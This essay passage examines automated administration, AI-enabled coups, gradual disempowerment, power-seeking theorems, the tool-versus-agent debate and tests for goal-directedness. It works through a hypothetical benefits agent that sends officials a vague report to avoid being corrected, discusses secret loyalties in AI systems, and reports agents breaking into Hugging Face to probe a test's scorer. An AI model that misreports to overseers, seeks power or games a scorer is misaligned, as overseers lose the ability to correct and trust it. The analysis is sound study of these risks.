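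Arendt's description fits some automated offices rather well. In January 2026 the Australian information commissioner's office published a study of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. But Arendt was writing about offices staffed by people, so software can't be the origin of the problem. An automated office that publishes its rules and names someone who can change a decision may be easier to argue with than evasive clerks.

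The more worrying change is that rulers may no longer need people to cooperate. In the same essay, Arendt argues that nobody has ever ruled by violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler depends on police and informers. She could think of only one development that might change this, an army of robot soldiers that would let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button. Weber had already observed that a bureaucracy is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An occupying army only has to replace the top officials. Arendt's remaining safeguard was that the officials below them are people and may say no.

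### The arithmetic of refusal

The argument that software weakens this safeguard runs:

1. A leader who wants to do something grossly unlawful to a large number of people needs many officials to carry it out.
2. Some of those officials may refuse, and their refusals can stop the order or deter the leader from giving it.
3. Software that does the officials' work will carry out the order.
4. So a government that replaces officials with software loses a check on the worst things it might do.

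Suppose an order can be carried out only if 200 officials all comply, and each has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If software reduces the number of officials needed to 5, the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%, even though each official is as likely to refuse as before.

Independence means that knowing one official's choice doesn't help you predict another's. But officials read the same newspapers and fear the same minister. Suppose that half the time they are all too afraid to refuse, and that the rest of the time each has a 4% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 2%, but the chance that at least one official refuses can't exceed 50%, however many officials there are.

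| Officials needed | Chance that all comply, if independent | Chance that all comply, with a shared mood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 56% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 50% |

Whether each official is indispensable matters even more. If any 190 of the 200 are enough, the independent officials will carry out the order more than 99% of the time, because on average only four refuse. Leaders can also replace officials who refuse. When President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy refused, and the third-ranking official carried out the dismissal the same evening.

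There is evidence for the second premise, but it is mixed. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, whose members voted it down within three hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the resistance of citizens and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. But the Robodebt officials mostly went along with an unlawful scheme for years. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest why office work may encourage compliance. He told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake, and 26 of 40 went on to the highest voltage. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. When two other participants, who were actors, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Critics have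 since argued that many of Milgram's volunteers realised the shocks were fake.

Officials can also refuse lawful orders. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Making it easier for officials to disobey will protect some citizens and obstruct others. The argument for keeping officials who can refuse is strongest for extreme orders, where losing that check could do far more harm than many ordinary acts of obstruction.

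The third premise is true of the systems described so far, none of which checks whether an instruction is lawful. But people still maintain these systems, and as discretion moves to a handful of designers and administrators, the power to refuse an order moves with it. Any one of them may be able to stop an order that a single clerk could not, but they are few, and a leader can choose them carefully.

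### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought take this argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who have seized power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI could do that work instead. They describe three ways this might help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people go on to deploy. Or a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems that are better than human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

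With existing technology, one database administrator could use a benefits program to stop the income of everyone on a list, which once required hundreds of clerks. The administrator couldn't use it to occupy a parliament. The rest of the scenario is conjecture about systems that can replace soldiers and senior officials as well as clerks, and nobody has carried out such a coup.

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build AI systems that follow the law, refuse to help with a coup and don't answer to one person. They also want outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar law-following AI. If such systems worked, the third premise would be false. But 200 copies of one model would probably react to an order in the same way, so in the arithmetic they count as closer to one official than to 200. If the model refused dependably,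 it would stop the order everywhere, but a successful trick or a secret change to the model would remove every refusal at once.

### When nobody gives the order

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments without a coup leader, a conspiracy or a rebellious machine. They argue that states serve citizens partly because they depend on them, not only for votes but also to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. A government that treats its citizens badly enough may therefore face strikes, disobedience and lost tax revenue. If AI systems did most of that work, and most tax came from the companies running them, the government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Elections might continue but have less and less influence over what the government does.

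Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about the economy and culture, and claim that changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could press the state for rules that suit the companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

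States funded by oil give a rough test of the claim about taxes, because they also need less from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence suggests at most that a state's need for its citizens is one influence among several. It doesn't show what would happen if a state needed its people for hardly anything, because no such state has existed yet.

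In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch explains how such a drift could continue even if many people disliked it. He describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which are hard to stop (robust) and don't depend much on who carries out each step (agent-agnostic). In his main example, companies automate their management because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their industries eventually use up resources that people need to live. If one company drops out, a competitor takes over its part and the process continues.

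Competition between government agencies could replace officials with software even if nobody wants an office without people. Suppose a finance ministry rewards agencies that lower their cost per decision. One manager keeps her assessors, overspends and loses her job, and her successor buys the software. This weakens the idea that harm keeps coming back after someone tries to prevent it only when an agent is behind it. An official with a grudge would look for another way to refuse a claim, but budget pressure can also bring a harm back, because managers who resist it are replaced.

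Critch's examples are stories rather than measurements, and the administrative record is less bleak. Australia ended Robodebt, Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, and senators from several parties want to give aged-care assessors their override back. These processes were hard to change, but courts and legislatures still had some power over them. Critch could correctly reply that all this happened while governments depended on people at every level, but that also means the cases can't confirm his prediction.

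### Automation as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work and because law and caution slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. People would remain in charge and spend more of their time specifying tasks and supervising systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality and concentrated power. They think restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power further, so they favour resilience, which includes spreading resources and knowledge widely.

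The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies most strongly to the coup and gradual disempowerment scenarios, which both assume that AI will take over a very large share of the work that governments and economies need done. Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute this argument, because it is about adoption. If adoption takes decades, voters and courts will have many chances to correct mistakes like those in aged care.

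It is less reassuring about simple software. The aged-care tool is very normal technology, but the law required assessors across a whole country to use it, and so removed a decision from them. Governments can adopt a system quickly by making it compulsory. Human supervision doesn't help if the supervisor has no authority to change the result.

Correction may also become harder over time. Wuttke and colleagues argue that once software has replaced an office's human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make it hard to take the work back. They call this "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency hide the growing dependence. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, people who read about such gains trusted the government more but felt less in control. When the text instead emphasized risks such as irreversible dependence, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. The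 experiment measured attitudes and did not test whether an office can reverse course.

How easily an agency can restore its officials' discretion probably depends on who still works there. Australia's aged-care programme has kept its assessors, so Parliament could amend an Act to give them back the power to override a result. The Dutch student-grant office lost its allocating officers and then most of its form processors, so it would have to train people to make the decisions again before it could give them any discretion.

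## The argument that a tool is safer than an agent

If the Australian Parliament restores aged-care assessors' power to override the assessment software, the software won't try to prevent it. In the cases so far, officials, budgets and slow courts delayed correction, but the software never did. Many people who worry about advanced AI think a system with a goal could try to prevent correction, because correction would interfere with the goal. That would be a reason for governments to prefer tools to agents. In 2012 two writers debated in detail how much safety this preference would provide.

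### What a goal is supposed to add

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as gaining resources, continuing to operate and protecting their goals from change. A chess-playing robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off unless its designers take precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He wrote that some intermediate aims, or instrumental subgoals, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

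The imaginary agent that suspends payments to lower total overpayments shows how this could work in an office. Suppose it saves €1 million a month if it is allowed to suspend payments and €0.2 million if it is not. Officials will review it after the first month, with 11 months of the year left. There is an 80% chance that they will forbid the suspensions if the agent's report describes them frankly, and a 10% chance if the report gives only the total saved.

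- With the frank report, the expected saving over the 11 months is 0.8 × €2.2 million + 0.2 × €11 million = €3.96 million.
- With the vague report, it is 0.1 × €2.2 million + 0.9 × €11 million = €10.12 million.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected savings sends the vague report, even if it has no survival instinct and no dislike of officials. Robodebt's averaging rule could not have done this, because its output depended on the income figures and not on what officials might do next.

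The calculation holds only if the agent can predict how officials will react, controls what they read, and counts savings from the months after the review. It must also have no other aim, such as candour, that outweighs about €6 million. An agent that counted only the current month's savings would gain nothing by being vague. However, Krueger and colleagues found that some training methods produce systems that give up reward now for a better position later.

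### What the power-seeking theorem proves

This example uses one goal, chosen to make the point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether most goals would favour avoiding shutdown. They modelled an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

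In their small example, the agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or go into one of two rooms. It can settle permanently in four places: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state in the right room makes staying switched on best. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. So if you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the shuffled versions. Turner and Tadepalli later raised this to at least three-quarters for the same example, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make it best to die immediately.

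"Power" has an exact meaning in this work. It is the reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over the goals it might turn out to have:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, since the agent gets only one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or settle in one other state, its power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws. With nine such states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

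The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that in real tasks some information is hidden, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The original theorem also counts every shuffle equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. The further claim that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

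In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the gap between the theorem and catastrophe is very wide. He separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that agents will therefore pursue it. The strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity, and the argument that humanity faces extinction or permanent subjection needs this claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

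He also doubts that we can predict what an agent will do by counting the goals produced by swapping values between outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values describes someone who prefers robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. In another example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep and never leave. By the theorem's count, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just a larger set of states equivalent to shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

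I think that objection rules out reading the theorem as a forecast, because the modeller decides how many states to draw.

It does not affect the overpayment example, because that example depends on one narrow goal and not on a count of possible goals. An agent can mislead a benefits office without seeking power over humanity. Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o, a language model, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan in conversation, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had a task to finish and the means to act.

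In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. That looks like an instrumental subgoal, though it falls far short of Thorstad's strongest claim.

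### Karnofsky's distinction

If the trouble comes from goals, one answer is to build systems without them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to design a safe superintelligent agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. He describes a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step and different second steps:

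1. Both calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a set of data, D.
2. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. The agent executes A.

Karnofsky's tool therefore does more than the tools in earlier sections. It compares possible actions, which the child-benefit rules and the Dutch fraud score never did, and stops before carrying one out.

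Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Any behaviour can be described as maximising some quantity, but no such quantity drives the whole program. Google Maps has no goal that is served when the driver obeys, so Karnofsky sees no reason for it to trick anyone. He admits that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he rules out deliberate deception about the result.

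The argument depends on separating the two steps. If programmers can isolate the calculation, they can have the software display the result instead of acting on it, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all software of the time allowed this. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could answer aloud on television or list its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought a system with general intelligence would probably work the same way, listing and scoring actions before executing any, but said he wasn't highly confident of it. Programmers often can't identify where scoring ends in a modern neural network, but they can still decide whether anything carries out its recommendations.

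Karnofsky also considered the objection that a planner needs data, and that gathering data is an action. His tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it reports this and explains why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could let it gather some kinds of data unsupervised once experience had shown that their approval added nothing.

He complained that the Singularity Institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. Omohundro's paper, for instance, defines an artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. An argument that starts from this definition can't show that a system without goals would acquire the same drives.

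### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought the English description "just make suggestions" hid most of the difficulty, and he tried to show this by asking how each step of Karnofsky's program would work.

Karnofsky had sketched the calculation as a loop that scores every possible action and keeps the best. Yudkowsky replied that no program could do this for hard problems, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He would start with a standard method called A\* search, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

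*f* = *g* + *w* × *h*

where *g* is the cost of the route so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. If *w* is 1, the search finds the best route. A larger *w* usually makes it faster but guarantees only that the route costs no more than *w* times the best one. With *w* at 1.5, a driver whose best route takes 60 minutes might see one that takes 90.

Some problems are much harder to search than a road map. Checking whether a list of moves solves a Rubik's Cube is easy, but mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough. They had to invent new methods and run them on many computers. A planner that outdid people at such problems would need to do original research and write its own code, so it would be far more complicated than a loop that scores options. Its answer would depend on which solutions were easy to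 reach with its methods, as well as on P, so an official who had checked P carefully might still not know what sort of plan to expect.

This weakens the claim that a tool's reasoning would be transparent, but approximation alone doesn't make a plan harmful. For example, a driver who gets the second-best route only arrives later.

Yudkowsky's objection about explanations is more serious. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so any explanation a person could read has to leave out nearly all of it. Something has to choose what to include, and Yudkowsky asked what rule it would use.

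If the program chooses whatever makes the user's predictions most accurate, it may change the user's behaviour so that the predictions come true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and ends his life, which makes the forecast correct and removes the disease at no cost. If the program instead chooses the explanation that leads to the best outcome, it may choose a false one because it gets the user to act. He didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

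Both failures come from programs that select words for their effect on the reader. Such a program is already an agent, even if its only action is to display text. Karnofsky could reply that his tool would fill in a fixed template, listing the five highest-scoring plans with the predicted effects of each, and would never calculate how the reader might respond. That would remove the incentive to manipulate, but a fixed template may explain a complicated plan badly. Designers who want better explanations have to decide what counts as better, and some obvious measures, such as how often users accept the advice, would reward persuasion.

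The last part of Yudkowsky's reply concerns plans that nobody can check. A planner might claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. When he wrote, people couldn't work out from the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have had to trust the answer unless they made the protein and tested it. Biologists can now also compare such a claim with the output of separate structure-prediction software. People can therefore sometimes check a plan that they can't judge by reading it. A benefits office could try a proposed procedure in a few branches first, but the trial would reveal harm only if the harm appeared during the trial and the office measured the right things.

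Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software, such as a car's stability control, acts without asking anyone, because human advice is often too slow or costly.

### Search that finds harmful plans

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a tool as a system that nobody designed to behave in a goal-directed way. He argues that a powerful enough search could still be dangerous, either because of the solution it finds or because of the way it looks for one.

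A search returns whatever scores well, including solutions that its users would never have thought to forbid. Bostrom describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators normally need capacitors, but the search had none available. The winning circuit looked as if it shouldn't work, but the researchers found that it was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The search had found this circuit by keeping and varying the ones that scored best, with no goal of its own and no information about radios.

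A free radio signal hurts nobody, but an equally unexpected plan for an economy or a benefits system could do a lot of damage. If the scoring rule leaves out something people care about, a stronger search makes such a plan more likely, because it examines more of the strange options that happen to score well.

Bostrom also worries about what a program might do while its search is still running. A sophisticated program might begin by planning where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The plan might also include getting more computers and making sure that nobody interrupted the search, because both would improve the chances of finding an answer, even though the designers had only asked the program to solve a problem. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build agents on purpose, with goals that people could inspect, than to let agent-like behaviour emerge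 from a search by accident.

The two dangers require different protections. A harmful solution does nothing until somebody carries it out, so a person who reads it first has a chance to stop it. But if the search itself can rent computers or send messages, it may do harm before anyone reads the solution. Karnofsky's fixed data set would prevent this, provided engineers cut the program off from everything else while it runs. Many current AI systems search the web and run code before they answer, so their users have already given up part of that protection.

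### Doing nothing by default

Defenders of tools can argue that tools are safer even if their advice is sometimes bad, because a tool only answers questions and does nothing between them. Somebody has to carry out a harmful plan that a tool recommends, whereas an agent will carry out its own harmful plan unless somebody notices and stops it.

How much safer a tool is depends on the person who reviews its plans. Suppose one plan in 20 is seriously harmful. An unsupervised agent carries out 5 harmful plans in every 100. If an official reviews a tool's plans and catches 70% of the harmful ones, the office carries out 1.5. If the official approves everything, the office carries out all 5. The Dutch student-grant office and Michigan's fraud findings give some reason to expect lazy approval.

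Waiting also limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices at first. Officials who begin to distrust a tool can stop consulting it, and the tool gains nothing by persuading them to continue. The vague report in the earlier example was worth €6 million only to a system that would still be trying to cut overpayments after the review.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions an assumption behind the whole dispute, which is that a superintelligence would be the mind of a rational agent. Studies of superintelligence typically imagine such an agent pursuing a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Theorists first developed this model as an idealisation of human decision-makers. Drexler proposes instead that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a particular task. If so, the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom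 describe would not come automatically with intelligence. Other researchers have tried to work out how to build question-answering systems that have no goals. But Drexler's proposal doesn't rule out failures like Bostrom's oscillator, because even a service with a narrow task can return a solution that nobody wanted.

### A planner recommends harder appeals

A hypothetical benefits agency asks a planner in tool mode which change to its procedures would cut overpayments most next year. Each year the agency stops benefits to 10,000 families because its records conflict. Of those families, 6,000 appeal and 4,000 win back an average of €3,000 each. The tribunal is right every time, but nobody corrects the agency's records afterwards, so its database still counts the restored €12 million as overpaid.

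The planner predicts that a longer appeal form and a two-week deadline would reduce the number of successful appeals from 4,000 to 1,000. With 3,000 fewer successful appeals at €3,000 each, recorded overpayments would fall by €9 million, and the planner ranks this plan first.

| Plan (invented figures) | Fall in recorded overpayments | Real overpayments prevented | Money withheld from entitled families |
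|---|---|---|---|
| Make appeals harder | €9 million | €0 | €9 million |
| Get monthly pay data from employers | €5 million | €5 million | €0 |
| Remind families to report changes | €3 million | €3 million | €0 |

Several people contributed to this result before the planner ran. Clerks left the old records uncorrected, so D was wrong. An analyst chose recorded overpayments as P, which gives no weight to money the agency owes but doesn't pay. Someone also included appeal procedures among the things the planner could change. The ranking is correct given those inputs. The display might show only the first column of figures, under a heading like "streamlined appeals". Families lose nothing until an official approves the plan and the agency introduces the new form.

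Supporters of Karnofsky's argument can accept all of this, because he said from the start that a tool might rank the wrong option first. The official can ask why making appeals harder would lower overpayments, see that the savings come from families who would have won, and change P. If the planner subtracts money withheld from entitled families, the appeals plan scores zero and the option that uses employers' data ranks first. An agent with the original P and the authority to rewrite forms might already have shortened the deadline. It might also resist the change to P, because the new P would lead to smaller cuts in recorded overpayments.

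Yudkowsky's side could answer that the case is too easy, because any reader can recognise "make appeals harder" as a suspicious plan. A stronger planner might recommend 40 small changes to letters, deadlines and web pages that each look sensible but together reduce the number of appeals. An official who read all 40 might not notice the combined effect. If the designers had trained the planner to write summaries that officials approve, the summary would probably not draw attention to the families either.

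On Bostrom's account, the planner's bad plan was an ordinary result of search, and deleting that one plan won't fix the problem. If the official forbids any change to the appeal form and runs the planner again, it might recommend holding every hearing in the capital, for a predicted €8 million. The planner is only applying the same P to a shorter list, though an observer could easily think it was determined to stop appeals. It would not have produced the second plan if the official hadn't asked again, whereas an agent would have gone on to that plan without being asked. This difference provides little protection if the official keeps asking and approves the first plan that isn't forbidden.

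The defenders' best reply is that such an official is the problem, and that a more careful one could reject the whole list. This is true, but tool mode then protects families only when the official doesn't want the harmful plan. Robodebt's managers left the telephone number off their letters without any software suggesting it. A manager who has promised the finance ministry €9 million in savings might understand every column of the table and still choose the first plan. 3,000 families would then each be €3,000 poorer, although the planner had only answered a question.

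## Tests for whether a system pursues a goal

An official who prefers tools to agents must be able to tell which the office is buying. Some cases are easy. Google Maps is a tool, and the imaginary program that suspends benefits to cut overpayments is an agent. But suppliers call all sorts of products "assistants", and the engineers who train a neural network can't point to a line of code that contains its goal, if it has one. Researchers have therefore designed tests that involve observing a system or experimenting on it.

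Three versions of a benefits system make useful test cases:

- A **rule engine** pays or refuses each claim according to conditions that people wrote.
- A **risk model** scores each claim for the chance of an overpayment, and officials check the high scores. Staff retrain it every January on the previous year's files.
- A **language model** has instructions to reduce overpayments. Ordinary code around it, which engineers call a scaffold, feeds it the files and carries out what it decides, such as writing to a family or suspending a payment.

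### The intentional stance

The tests build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics and what one knows about how the thing is built. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and working out what such an agent would do.

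Physics predicts the curved path of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path has that shape. A good player can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, though nobody could predict the move from its circuits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as roughly that no fact independent of an observer makes something an agent. On this view, we can only say how well it fits to describe a system as an agent.

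People often describe office software this way. A clerk might tell the mother who lost her child benefit that "the computer thinks you live abroad". That predicts the refusal, but so does "your record lists you as living abroad, and the software has a rule to reject such records", which doesn't mention thinking.

### Every behaviour fits some goal

With enough ingenuity, one can find a goal that fits any system's behavior, as became clear in a dispute about what theorems on rational choice imply for AI.

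Suppose someone would pay €1 to swap tea for coffee, €1 to swap coffee for juice, and €1 to swap juice for tea. After three swaps she has her tea back and is €3 poorer. Coherence arguments start from losses like this and show that, under a few further conditions, anyone who avoids such losses acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals, because it wouldn't waste resources this way.

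In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation.

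Any machine's behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which could be described as wanting 20°. The paper also cites an old result about inferring goals from behaviour: a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because no other action would have earned more.

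Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. According to the comment, his argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts points out that the worry about advanced AI doesn't depend on the theorems. If some systems very competently pursue goals that differ from ours, we face a serious risk however they came to have those goals.

Only evidence about particular systems can show which ones pursue goals. A useful test has to exclude some systems, at least the twitching creature and the broken thermostat.

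### Goal or mechanism?

The test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose is a contest between two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation gives the output for each input. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will do what serves it. The contest has four steps:

1. List the possible mechanisms, and calculate how probable each one makes the observed behaviour.
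2. List the possible goals, and work out what an agent with each goal would do, allowing for some mistakes. Then calculate how probable each goal makes the behaviour.
3. Average the probabilities within each list, with weights that can favour simpler explanations. Call the results *M*(device) and *M*(agent).
4. If both kinds of explanation seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

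P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal on their list was to reach one of the balloons. The mechanisms were rules that determined the next move based on the last move and what was in the square ahead, such as "turn when facing a wall". There are about 280 trillion such rules.

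| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Mechanism | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Goal | about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Goal | almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Mechanism | about 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be good at reaching its goal. The balloon was hard to reach, so arriving there at all was strong evidence that the triangle was pursuing it. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. A mechanism explained this path better than a goal did until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals, after which a goal explained it much better.

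A simplified version of the test compares one mechanism with one goal for the rule engine. Suppose an auditor has 200 of the engine's decisions and knows which families were entitled. In 4 cases, a clerk had typed the wrong country. The mechanism is "it follows the residence rule", and the goal is "it tries to pay entitled families and nobody else". Assume each explanation allows a 1% chance of a slip in every decision. The rule predicts all 200 decisions correctly, and the goal gets 4 wrong. Each miss multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the 4 misses multiply them by 99⁴, about 96 million.

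The verdict depends on which goals the auditor lists. If the list included "it tries to make its decisions match the rule", behaviour could never separate that explanation from "it follows the rule", because both predict the same decisions. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a similar case. "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so the thermostat is on the borderline between device and agent.

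This test might even classify the risk model as an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. On its own, the network picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. The risk model may also consist of thousands of numbers, and "it tries to guess what investigators will write" is shorter. For the language model, "it tries to lower overpayments" is far shorter than a list of its billions of numbers, so the test would probably favor the goal description if the model followed its instructions.

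This is a weakness if the aim is to find systems that might resist correction, because the risk model calculates the same score whatever happens afterwards. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The test uses only a system's behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock as having the goal of stopping the water. Xu and Rivera add that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids.

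### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. A rock stuck in a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't grow to fit a wider pipe. Ordinary observation can't show whether a system would adapt, so a tester has to change the effects of its actions and see whether its way of choosing changes.

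Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left with 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it heads left, the probability is 30%.

If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will start to head left, whereas a clockwork mouse will keep heading right.

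Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure with two further checks. The first removes every effect of the system's choices. If the mouse's direction made no difference to where it went, an agent would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice or the cheese, so a system that still responded would be doing so for some other reason. The second check separates ends from means. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was standing, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted the cheese and that its position was only a means of getting it.

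The rule engine fails this test. Suppose a new law automatically gives every family refused child benefit the same amount from another fund. Refusals no longer save the state money, but the engine goes on refusing the same records.

An office could give the language model a similar test on invented families. In one set of runs, suspending payments lowers total overpayments. In the other, suspending payments raises the total, and the files include this information. A model that suspends payments in the first set and writes letters in the second is choosing actions for their effects. The model must be able to learn of the change, because otherwise a failure to adapt shows only that it didn't know.

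Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy usually isn't an agent after training ends, because it can no longer adapt. They had in mind programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or control a robot. A language model's weights also stay fixed after training, but if it reads a file saying that suspensions have stopped working, it can act differently the same day.

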